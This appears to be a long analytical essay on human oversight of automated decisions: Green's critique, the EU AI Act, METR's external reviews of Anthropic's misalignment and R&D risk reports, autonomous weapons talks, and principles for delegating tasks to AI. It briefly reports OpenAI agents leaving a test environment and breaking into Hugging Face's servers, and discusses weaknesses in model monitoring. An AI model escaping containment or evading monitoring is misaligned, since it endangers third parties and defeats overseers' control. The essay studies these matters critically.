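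He found three approaches. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely, though they suggest that the reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all other relevant information.

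Green argues that none of these reliably protects people. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reading it. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and he cites a large body of research suggesting that they usually don't. Police in London thought matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule programs that predict reoffending, but often to jail people the program would release, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

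The conditions for meaningful oversight don't solve the problem either. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and in one experiment, showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also thinks overseeing an algorithm is harder than it looks, since agencies adopt one because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

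Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Green cites a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled many erroneous risk scores. Vaccaro and colleagues' results also suggest that reviewers can help when they are better at the task than the AI. But Riedl and Weidmann found that fixed advice made people do worse wherever the AI was wrong. This supports Green on the point that matters most for oversight, because reviewers are there to catch the AI's errors and most officials get fixed advice.

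Reviewers can be useful even when their average results are poor. Even the deferential reviewers in the benefits office spared some honest claimants. A reviewer may also be the only person a claimant can talk to, which has value even if she rarely changes a decision. Green objects to treating reviewers as the reason a system is safe to use, but he doesn't want to remove them.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable

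Green's second criticism is that these rules legitimise flawed algorithms. His clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about the program's errors and about fairness to defendants, but thought that judges' discretion was a sufficient safeguard. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green replies that such a program is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and that it must then be good enough to do so.

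The rules can also shift blame down to the people who use the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, and both the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators should have checked more carefully, but the chief and the companies had decided that investigators would use the system. Green would make operators' accountability depend partly on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm at all and whether the operators could reasonably be expected to catch its errors.

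The evidence for this second criticism is weaker than for the first. Experiments show that people overrule algorithms badly, but Green supports the claim about legitimation only with examples, which don't show how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if the law had not offered a reviewer as a safeguard. Whatever the number, a reviewer's presence is no reason to accept a fault she can't correct. And even a reviewer who caught every false match would not satisfy someone who objects to the police scanning crowds at all.

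### Justify first, then ask the public

Green wants institutions to examine a system before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify the system. It has to show that the proposed use doesn't cross a "red line". A use crosses this line if it would be unjust even with an accurate algorithm. The agency then has to consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far anyone can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

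| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people; algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people; algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing the combination first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, then with the officials who would use the algorithm, and monitoring it after adoption. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology in this way.

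This is more specific than Gogoshin's front-end control because it sets out who must agree and what they must see before they do. In the benefits office, the tests would have shown whether to expect 147 wrongful penalties or 441.

The procedure would also cost money. A large welfare agency can afford two rounds of experiments, but a small town may not be able to. Towns could share results, but Green notes that officials' reactions depend on how each agency introduces an algorithm, so a test in one town is only a rough guide to another. He limits the procedure to high-stakes decisions, which removes much of this objection.

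Delaying the AI can also harm people. Suppose the benefits office gets 10,000 claims a month and checks 670 at random, which penalises 197 honest people. With the AI, that number would fall to 147 if the reviewers are attentive or rise to 441 if they are deferential. Each month of waiting therefore causes 50 extra wrongful penalties in the first case and prevents 244 in the second. Waiting for the test means fewer expected wrongful penalties if the chance of deferential reviewers is above 17 per cent (50 ÷ 294). The office would also miss at least 150 frauds a month while it waited, so someone who cares a lot about fraud would accept a higher risk of deferential reviewers. But given the evidence on automation bias, few officials could be confident that the chance was below 17 per cent.

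Majority prejudice is a more serious problem. Voters who have never claimed benefits might approve a system that wrongly penalises people with irregular hours six times as often as others. Publishing the figures wouldn't help if the majority didn't mind them. Green thinks of the public mainly as a check on agencies, and he points to American cities where campaigners won bans on facial recognition. His red lines would protect minorities from some uses, but if the same majority draws the lines, it can leave out the ones it finds inconvenient. A high-stakes system should therefore need public approval, but courts should still be able to enforce a limit on any group's risk, whatever the vote.

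### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies more on human reviewers than Green would. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to monitor it and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system appears to put people at risk, the deployer must suspend it and inform the supplier and the regulator.

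These duties resemble the conditions for meaningful oversight that Green found inadequate, though they improve on many of the laws he surveyed by giving the deployer a duty to stop. Neither article requires a deployer to show by experiment that its reviewers catch errors. The Act requires public bodies to assess how many high-risk systems affect people's rights before using them, and to notify a regulator. This covers part of Green's first stage, but the Act has no equivalent of his second, in which the public can reject a system.

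Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives suppliers more time to prepare but makes people subject to these systems wait longer for protection. An agency could use the time to run the tests that Green recommends, but the law doesn't require it to.

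The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission's access and power therefore don't depend on a company's goodwill. Expertise is harder to get by law, but the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model for it. Although the Commission is outside the companies, its officials have to apply the balance between rights and innovation that Buddeberg wants citizens to question.

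### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has expertise and growing access but no legal power. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* on the risks from its own AI. One part concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm that misalignment might cause. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low.

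Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

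A poorly argued conclusion can still be correct, but that defence gets weaker as models become more capable. Doubt about the methods matters just as much. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high. A method returns the verdict "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 60 per cent of the time when it is high. After a "low" verdict, the chance of high risk is still about 6.6 per cent. If the method returned "low" only 5 per cent of the time when the risk was high, that chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent. A reassuring result is therefore weak evidence unless the method would probably have produced an alarming one if the risk were high.

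Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such material, since details of a weakness can help someone exploit it. But even a careful reader of all the public evidence would have thought too highly of the monitoring, and could have found this out only from someone with access to the withheld examples.

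In October, METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they couldn't compare it with Anthropic's records. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, none to their conclusions.

The terms of METR's other work in 2026 varied. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) assessed the ability of a model called Claude Mythos 5.1 to do AI research before the model was released. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

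| Review | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly Anthropic's answers, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks; also its own tests over ten working days | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment, October | Internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Research speed-up, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

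The public could see the least evidence from the review that had the most access. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a real danger if one worries that AI is advancing too quickly. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but not whether they would have reached the same conclusions from the full evidence.

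An outside examiner can show what a company's accurate public statement hides, in this case how close an estimate was to two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

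### Whether METR is independent enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to employees' access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Abdullahi (2026) reported the arrangement in October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which appeared before any of the autumn's risk reviews, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR has also acknowledged that it shares a building with some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, the kind of ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

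The objection about authority is correct. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access, so the comparison with banks makes METR's position look stronger than it is. The objection about ties is harder to assess. In October, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication, METR published a harsh judgement of the company's report, which friends trying to protect Anthropic probably wouldn't have written. But METR still agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows what either side would do if METR concluded that Anthropic had to withdraw a profitable model. An examiner with legally protected access would be better for that case.

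An examiner with no power over a company can still change what it does. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly. This works as long as the company cares what the examiner thinks of it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside examiners also depend on insiders willing to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

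In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

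The three researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR but gave him no more details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

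The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer. Judging the dismissals would require knowing what the rule was, what each researcher shared and whether OpenAI enforced the rule equally against others. Even if every researcher broke a reasonable rule, colleagues who don't know the details may become more cautious with evaluators. OpenAI would still need some rules about what employees may share, whatever its motives for the dismissals. A company could reduce both this caution and the risk of leaks by agreeing in writing with evaluators, before work begins, what staff may disclose and who decides in doubtful cases.

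### Who examines the examiners

Examiners need checking too, but this doesn't require an endless chain of superiors, because other examiners, the organisations they examine and their critics can all check them. Neither Anthropic nor Gyges has authority over METR, but Anthropic's comments led METR to improve the methodology of its October review, and Gyges criticised METR using METR's own disclosure of its ties.

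Such checks work only if an examiner publishes its methods, its conflicts of interest and what it had to leave out. They also need to come from people with different interests. For its risk report, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment. This may catch errors in reasoning, but Claude is Anthropic's product and the assessment concerns models like it, so the review can hardly count as external in any of the three senses. A second evaluator from the same social circle as METR would add expertise but perhaps little independence.

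These checks are weakest in how the examiner is chosen. A company that picks its own examiner can pick one it expects to be lenient, so the results can be too favourable without any misconduct. A regulator could instead choose the examiner, pay it from a levy on the industry and replace it after a few years. Regulators can also be too close to an industry, but courts can review their decisions and voters can replace the politicians who appoint them.

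## When it is permissible to hand a task to autonomous AI

An examiner, however independent, needs a standard for deciding whether a task should have gone to AI at all. A theory of how AI should behave is not enough, because an AI can behave well while doing a task that nobody should have given it.

### Good machines and right uses

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics*, distinguishes AI systems as objects, which are tools that people make and use, from AI systems as subjects, which would have an ethics of their own. The issues that AI raises as an object include privacy, bias and employment. Machine ethics, the study of how AI systems themselves should act, treats AI as a subject.

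Even a complete theory of how machines should behave would leave open which uses of them are right. A novelist can rightly think up village names with a program that makes up facts, though such a program falls short of any plausible standard for machines. A program that recognises every face correctly may meet the standard, but a government would still be wrong to use it to list everyone who attends a protest.

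The two subjects overlap because engineers can train a model to refuse some wrongful requests. But a model has only the information people give it. The AI in the benefits office has no record of whether managers have dismissed the reviewers or closed the appeals desk, and both affect whether the office may rely on it.

### Four candidate principles

Four principles for the use of AI are worth testing.

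1. Performance: handing a task to autonomous AI is permissible if, and only if, no available alternative would do less harm than the resulting human-AI system.
2. Control: it is permissible only if the system is under meaningful human control or the remaining risk is morally acceptable.
3. Reasons: for certain serious decisions, it is permissible only if someone who can grasp what is at stake still makes the decision.
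4. Tool use: it is permissible only if the user keeps independent judgment and can justify the result.

Performance is meant as a complete test. The others only set conditions, so someone could accept several of them at once.

### Performance

Driving offers the clearest case for Performance. Human driving kills about a million people a year, according to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. If autonomous cars prevented only a tenth of those deaths, they would save about 100,000 lives a year. Anyone who still wanted humans to drive would have to explain what justified losing that many lives.

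Suppose an AI system could choose governments that did less harm than the ones voters choose. If performance alone determined when a task may be handed to AI, it would be permissible for a country to abolish elections. Most people would still think this wrong, because citizens have a claim to govern themselves.

A defender of Performance can reply that losing self-government is itself a harm. That saves the principle but makes it much less useful. If everything that might be wrong with a handover counts as a harm, Performance only requires people to choose the least bad option, and they still have to work out which one that is.

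### Control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains two conditions for such control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed.

- Tracking: the human-AI system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
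- Tracing: at least one relevant person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, to which others can trace its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects.

A thermometer, for example, tracks temperature alone, because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature and is unaffected by humidity. Similarly, someone who changes jobs whenever another employer offers more money, and never otherwise, tracks pay.

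Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also describe a hypothetical employer who uses an AI to score recorded job interviews. The AI learned from current employees' interviews and performance reviews, and it links facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. The employer wants good and more diverse recruits, but the AI may well track how closely candidates resemble current staff with good reviews. Nobody at the company gets an explanation of the scores, so tracing is doubtful too.

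Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and having a person in charge doesn't guarantee that a system meets them. Another of their examples is a car that can complete whole trips by itself but requires its driver to stay alert. The manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy, and the car doesn't check whether the driver is watching. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people's responsibility to match their ability and authority to control the system. This driver has the authority but, as in Tempe, probably can't stay alert for hours with nothing to do. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* likewise treats meaningful human control as a matter of designing the whole socio-technical system to fit people's reasons and capacities.

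The main argument for Control is that circumstances change. A system's safety record describes the past, and it can stay good for months after the conditions that produced it have gone. If the system responds to people's reasons and someone understands it, that person has a chance of correcting it before the harm shows up in the record.

Handing over a task can also increase control. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, cite Ezio di Nucci's argument that people use autonomous technologies to gain more control. A diabetic whose insulin pump adjusts its own doses gives up control over each dose but gains control over her blood sugar. The pump can satisfy the tracking condition because its doses follow what she has reason to want.

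The second half of the principle, about acceptable risk, draws on Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who say that a machine has a "control gap" if it poses more risk than is morally acceptable. In a later paper, *Artificial agents* (2024), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe the gap as a mismatch in which the agent has causal control over what it does but lacks the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. A driverless car that enters a closed lane has full causal control of its steering and brakes, but it doesn't use them to avoid the people working there. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also propose a "duty of moral control", which would give someone the job of closing such gaps.

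Allowing for acceptable risk makes Control less rigid. Doctors may prescribe a drug that nobody fully understands if trials have shown that it is safe, and the same could apply to an AI that has been tested in this way. But if "acceptable" only means "lower than the alternatives", Control permits everything that Performance does. To be a separate principle, Control needs a stricter standard, such as requiring that the risk be small, fairly evenly spread and expensive to reduce further.

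Under that stricter standard, Control can forbid too much. Suppose a storm cuts off an island that has no doctor, and 20 of its 100 seriously ill patients will die without treatment. A program that nobody understands, including its makers, could choose drugs from the clinic's store and reduce the deaths to 10. The program isn't under meaningful human control, and the remaining 10 per cent risk of death isn't small. Yet it is surely permissible for the islanders to use it, at least for patients who agree.

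### Reasons

A defendant may ask a judge to consider what five years away from her children would mean. A program's output can change in response to her words, but if nothing in the program understands what it is to lose those years, nobody has considered her request in the sense she meant. Defenders of Reasons think people are owed that consideration when others may imprison them, kill them or leave them destitute.

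Pope Leo XIV (2026) relies on a similar idea in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech he gave at the Vatican on 30 October. Quoting his own encyclical on AI, he says that machines have no experiences or bodies, and don't know from within what love, work, friendship and responsibility mean. He concludes that people must never delegate certain decisions, such as putting someone on a list of suspects, which risks reducing that person to a piece of data.

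The principle requires understanding rather than being human, so an AI that could grasp what is at stake would satisfy it. Leo thinks no machine grasps this, but people can accept or reject Reasons whether or not they agree with him about machines.

An implanted defibrillator is a difficult case for the principle. It determines within seconds whether to shock a patient's heart, and either a missed shock or an unnecessary one can kill. The device has no understanding, but it would be unreasonable to require a doctor to approve every shock.

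One reply is that the doctor and the patient made the real decision when they agreed to the implant. But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has also made a decision in advance, and so has a minister who approves a program that refuses benefits. The principle therefore has to specify how much a person can decide in advance. A reasonable answer is that someone must be able to take account of important reasons that are likely to arise only later. Few such reasons arise between the implant and the shock, but in a battle, a soldier may surrender after the commander has sent out the weapon.

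### Tool use

Mühlhoff (2026), in *From delegation to moral abdication*, classifies uses of language models by how people prompt them and build them into their work, not just by sector or task. He asks how much judgment the user delegates to the model and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge it draws on.

When a lecturer reads an essay and asks a model to tidy up her comments, she supplies the knowledge and delegates little judgment. If she pastes in an essay she hasn't read and asks for a grade, she delegates nearly all the judgment and may not know what standard the model applies. The two requests can look alike because both take a few seconds in the same window.

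Mühlhoff holds that using a language model is defensible only if it remains tool use. Users must keep control over the underlying knowledge, judge for themselves, and be able to justify their decisions and take responsibility for them. Otherwise, delegation may become "moral abdication". He uses automated grading and contract termination in public administration to show how interfaces and institutions can hide how much judgment people have given up. For example, an official might see a finished letter ending someone's contract, with a button to send it. This looks like help with writing, but the model may also have made the decision.

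The argument for Tool use is that people can't pass on a justification they don't have. If the contractor asks why he lost his contract, the official can forward the model's explanation, but she can't tell him whether it is true or whether it was her reason.

But suppose a traveller with a nut allergy uses a language model to translate his questions to a cook. He can't judge the translation independently, control the knowledge behind it or justify it. Using the model is still permissible, and ordering without asking would be reckless. The Tool use principle is more plausible if it covers only decisions that the user must justify to someone else. It would then apply to grades and contracts but not to the traveller's translation.

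### The principles applied to four cases

The first case is a driverless taxi on city streets that, like Waymo's, has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The second is a drone that selects and attacks people without anyone approving the target. We assume it mistakes civilians for soldiers half as often as human soldiers do. In the third, the AI in the benefits office refuses claims and fines claimants without anyone reviewing its decisions. In the last, a language model grades a practice essay that the lecturer doesn't read, and its grades are at least as close to an expert panel's as hers would be.

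| Is the handover permissible? | Performance | Control | Reasons | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it applies |
| Autonomous weapon | Only if adding human approval would do more harm | No | No | No |
| Benefits refusal | No | No | No | No |
| Practice essay | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Tool use counts against the taxi, because the passenger can't judge or justify the way it drives. But Mühlhoff wrote about language models, and his principle shouldn't cover every machine, because a taxi passenger doesn't owe anyone a justification for each turn. Control allows the taxi in cities although nobody steers it, because engineers can correct the software, regulators can withdraw the cars and the remaining risk is small. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want each system to have a "moral operational design domain", the range of situations in which it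 ought to operate, which can be narrower than the range in which it is able to. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but it ought to be used on nails. Freeways should be outside a Waymo's domain until it can deal with closed lanes, even though it is able to drive on them.

Reasons permits the taxi and forbids the weapon, even though both can kill, because killing someone is a failure for the taxi but is the weapon's task. People who build such a weapon let a machine choose whom to kill, and nobody considers that person's death before it happens. Control also forbids the weapon, as long as it can fail to recognize a surrender and hits many civilians. Having a legal representative take responsibility, as List proposes for high-stakes uses, would not help, because that person couldn't stop the attack either.

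Comparing the drone only with soldiers acting alone leaves out a third option, in which the drone can attack only when a soldier agrees. Suppose soldiers would wrongly attack 20 out of every 100 civilians they encounter, and the drone would attack ten. If both must agree, a civilian is attacked only when both make the mistake, which would happen to two in 100 if their mistakes were independent. Automation bias would raise that number, but to no more than ten, even if soldiers approved every attack. However, waiting for approval takes time, lets more enemy fighters escape and go on to kill, and relies on a radio link that the enemy can jam. The drone's better performance justifies letting it act alone only if these drawbacks outweigh the civilian lives saved by requiring approval.

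In the benefits office, all four principles currently rule out letting the AI act alone. Performance rules it out because attentive reviewers would spare 343 of the 490 honest people the AI flags, though they would also miss 18 more frauds. Control rules it out because the AI doesn't respond to facts outside its records, and because honest claimants with irregular hours face a 15 per cent risk of a wrongful penalty. Reasons and Tool use require someone to consider what a refusal would do to the claimant and be able to defend that refusal.

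The agreement would end if the AI improved enough. Suppose that in each round of 10,000 claims it wrongly flagged only one honest claimant and still flagged 180 frauds. Attentive reviewers would then spare 0.7 honest people on average and clear 18 frauds. Even if wrongly penalising someone is ten times as bad as missing a fraud, the office would do less harm without the reviewers. Control might also allow removing them, since the risk would be tiny, but Reasons and Tool use would still forbid it. The office could partly satisfy those two by letting the AI approve claims alone and sending only its refusals to a person. This is far cheaper than reviewing every claim, and hardly anyone whose claim is approved needs that decision to come from someone who understands what is at stake.

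The disagreement about the essay is over what grading is for. If grading is meant to tell a student how good her work is, an accurate model does that well. But a student who got 58 may want to discuss why, and a lecturer who hasn't read the essay can't do that. The lecturer also loses a chance to learn what her class has misunderstood, which comparing grades would not reveal. These are good reasons to side with Mühlhoff when an examination affects a degree. His principle seems too strict for a practice essay, provided students know that a model graded it and can ask the lecturer to read it.

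### Where the weapons talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly warned that the world was close to crossing the "moral red line" of machines targeting humans. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of the year.

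Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons at a week-long conference in Geneva in November, but formal negotiations did not open. During the conference, the ICRC urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, according to CNA's report of the same title (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the failure to open formal negotiations to Russia.

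The UN's head of disarmament affairs called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners saw it as two more years of delay. The campaigners have the better case. Activists say armed drones that can strike without human direction have already been used in a few conflicts, and the consensus rule will still apply in 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and agreed on a ban, which neither Russia nor the United States joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable, but it wouldn't bind the countries most likely to build them.

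### The Pope's position and the case against it

In his October speech, Leo encouraged the states meeting in Geneva to move towards a ban. He said that any decision about life, freedom or force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", in the English wording that Silverman quotes.

This can mean that a person must make each of these decisions, or that a machine may make them as long as a person oversees it and can step in. The Italian text doesn't settle which, because *controllo* can mean either control or checking. For weapons, Leo presumably means that a person must decide before anyone is killed. If oversight were enough, he could accept a drone that a commander can recall, and he wouldn't need a ban.

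The main arguments against this position predate his speech. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009, and Müller in 2016, that autonomous weapons could be good if they reduced casualties and war crimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that remotely controlled weapons already let armies kill without risk to themselves, so autonomous weapons would not be new in that respect. It also questions the worry about blame that led Sparrow to reject autonomous weapons, because digital records could help investigators in a conventional war identify who was responsible.

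Arkin and Müller's argument is serious, because it is better for a civilian to survive than to be killed after a human has considered her case. But it holds only if autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians, even when the enemy tries to deceive the weapons. They must also be better than drones whose choices a soldier has to approve. The encyclopedia now treats compliance with the laws of war as largely a technical issue. That is plausible for telling a tank from a bus, but less so for proportionality, which requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against a military advantage. There is no agreed scale for that comparison, so engineers can't test whether a machine gets it right.

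The encyclopedia also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argued in 2020 that people have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than to a human one. This challenges what Leo says about freedom. A prisoner gains little from having a human judge if that judge is prejudiced, and Green found that judges often overrule risk programs to jail people whom the programs would release. Leo can reply that he asks for effective and informed oversight, which a prejudiced or inattentive judge doesn't provide. That is a good reply, but it makes his standard hard to meet. Where no such oversight is available, he would have to reject the AI and leave the decision to the same judge.

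### When keeping a human in charge costs lives

Suppose a region gets 1,000 time-critical emergency calls a year. If a program sends the ambulances by itself, its mistakes kill 12 people. If a dispatcher has to confirm each choice first, she catches every mistake, but the delay kills 30. Requiring her approval therefore results in 18 more deaths a year.

The region could instead let the program send the ambulance at once while the dispatcher checks its choice and, if necessary, redirects the ambulance on the road. If she saves eight of the 12 this way, only four people die. The decision also remains subject to oversight in the looser of the two senses. This works because an ambulance can turn round, so it would not work for a drone strike, which nobody can undo once the missile has hit.

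Sometimes a person has no time to do anything useful. A ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and it may sink with its crew if its defence system waits for an officer's approval. Reasons doesn't clearly forbid the system to fire at a missile, which has nobody on board, but it forbids relying on the system if the target might be an airliner. The Vincennes disaster shows how easily a crew can mistake a civilian aircraft for a threat. Permission to fire without approval should therefore cover only targets that are too small or too fast to carry people.

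In other cases, people will die because a human is kept in charge, however the system is designed. That doesn't refute Reasons, because people accept deaths for the sake of other moral principles. Courts release suspects for lack of proof although some of them will kill again, and few people would prefer a court that jailed anyone who was probably dangerous. But the comparison supports Reasons only when the decision is to punish, harm or deprive someone. A person in an ambulance has no comparable interest in having a human understand her situation before help arrives. If requiring human approval makes her more likely to die, it protects nobody's claim, and she has good reason to object.

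### Whether there can be a duty to use AI

If Performance applies to every arrangement, including those without AI, then leaving a task to people would be impermissible whenever the AI would do less harm, so using the AI would be a duty and not merely permitted. Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision would similarly give the state a duty to provide one, since it is a right against the state.

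A limited duty of this kind is plausible. A hospital that refused a cheap, proven drug because its doctors preferred to rely on their own skill would wrong its patients, and largely the same is true if the proven treatment is an AI system. The duty depends on evidence about how the whole arrangement performs in similar conditions. The Swedish mammography trial gives a screening service that uses two radiologists a strong reason to adopt the AI, because screening with it found more cancers with less work. But the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so a service that waited for those results would not obviously be doing wrong. The trial also gives no reason to remove the radiologists, since it didn't test screening without them.

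Who bears the risk matters too. A patient may refuse an AI's help with her own treatment, even if refusing is unwise, but a driver has less freedom because he endangers cyclists and pedestrians who have not agreed to the risk. People have accepted the ordinary risks of one another's driving partly because there was no good alternative. As driverless taxis become cheap and common, that justification will weaken, though not for people who live where there are none. It will weaken first for people who are already unsafe to drive. Someone too tired to drive safely should not drive anyway, and has even less excuse when a driverless taxi is available.

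An army could also have a duty to use AI to block its own strikes, even if it is not permitted to let AI launch them. If a program can recognise civilians whom soldiers miss, and can block a strike in time, a commander who leaves it switched off exposes those civilians to a risk he could easily have reduced. The program would still need testing in battle conditions, because one that often mistook armed attackers for civilians could get the commander's own soldiers killed.

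## What people owe others when they delegate to AI

Someone who gives AI a suitable task can still wrong others, for instance by asking for a result and taking care not to find out how the AI gets it. Experiments on cheating suggest that the temptation to do this is strong.

### What delegation does to honesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first two main studies, participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and were paid according to the numbers reported, from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine do it, either by telling it what to report for each roll, choosing example reports to train it on (honest, partly dishonest or all sixes), or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

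| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| Machine, with explicit rules | About 75% |
| Machine, with chosen training examples | About 50% |
| Machine, with a goal set on a dial | About 15% |

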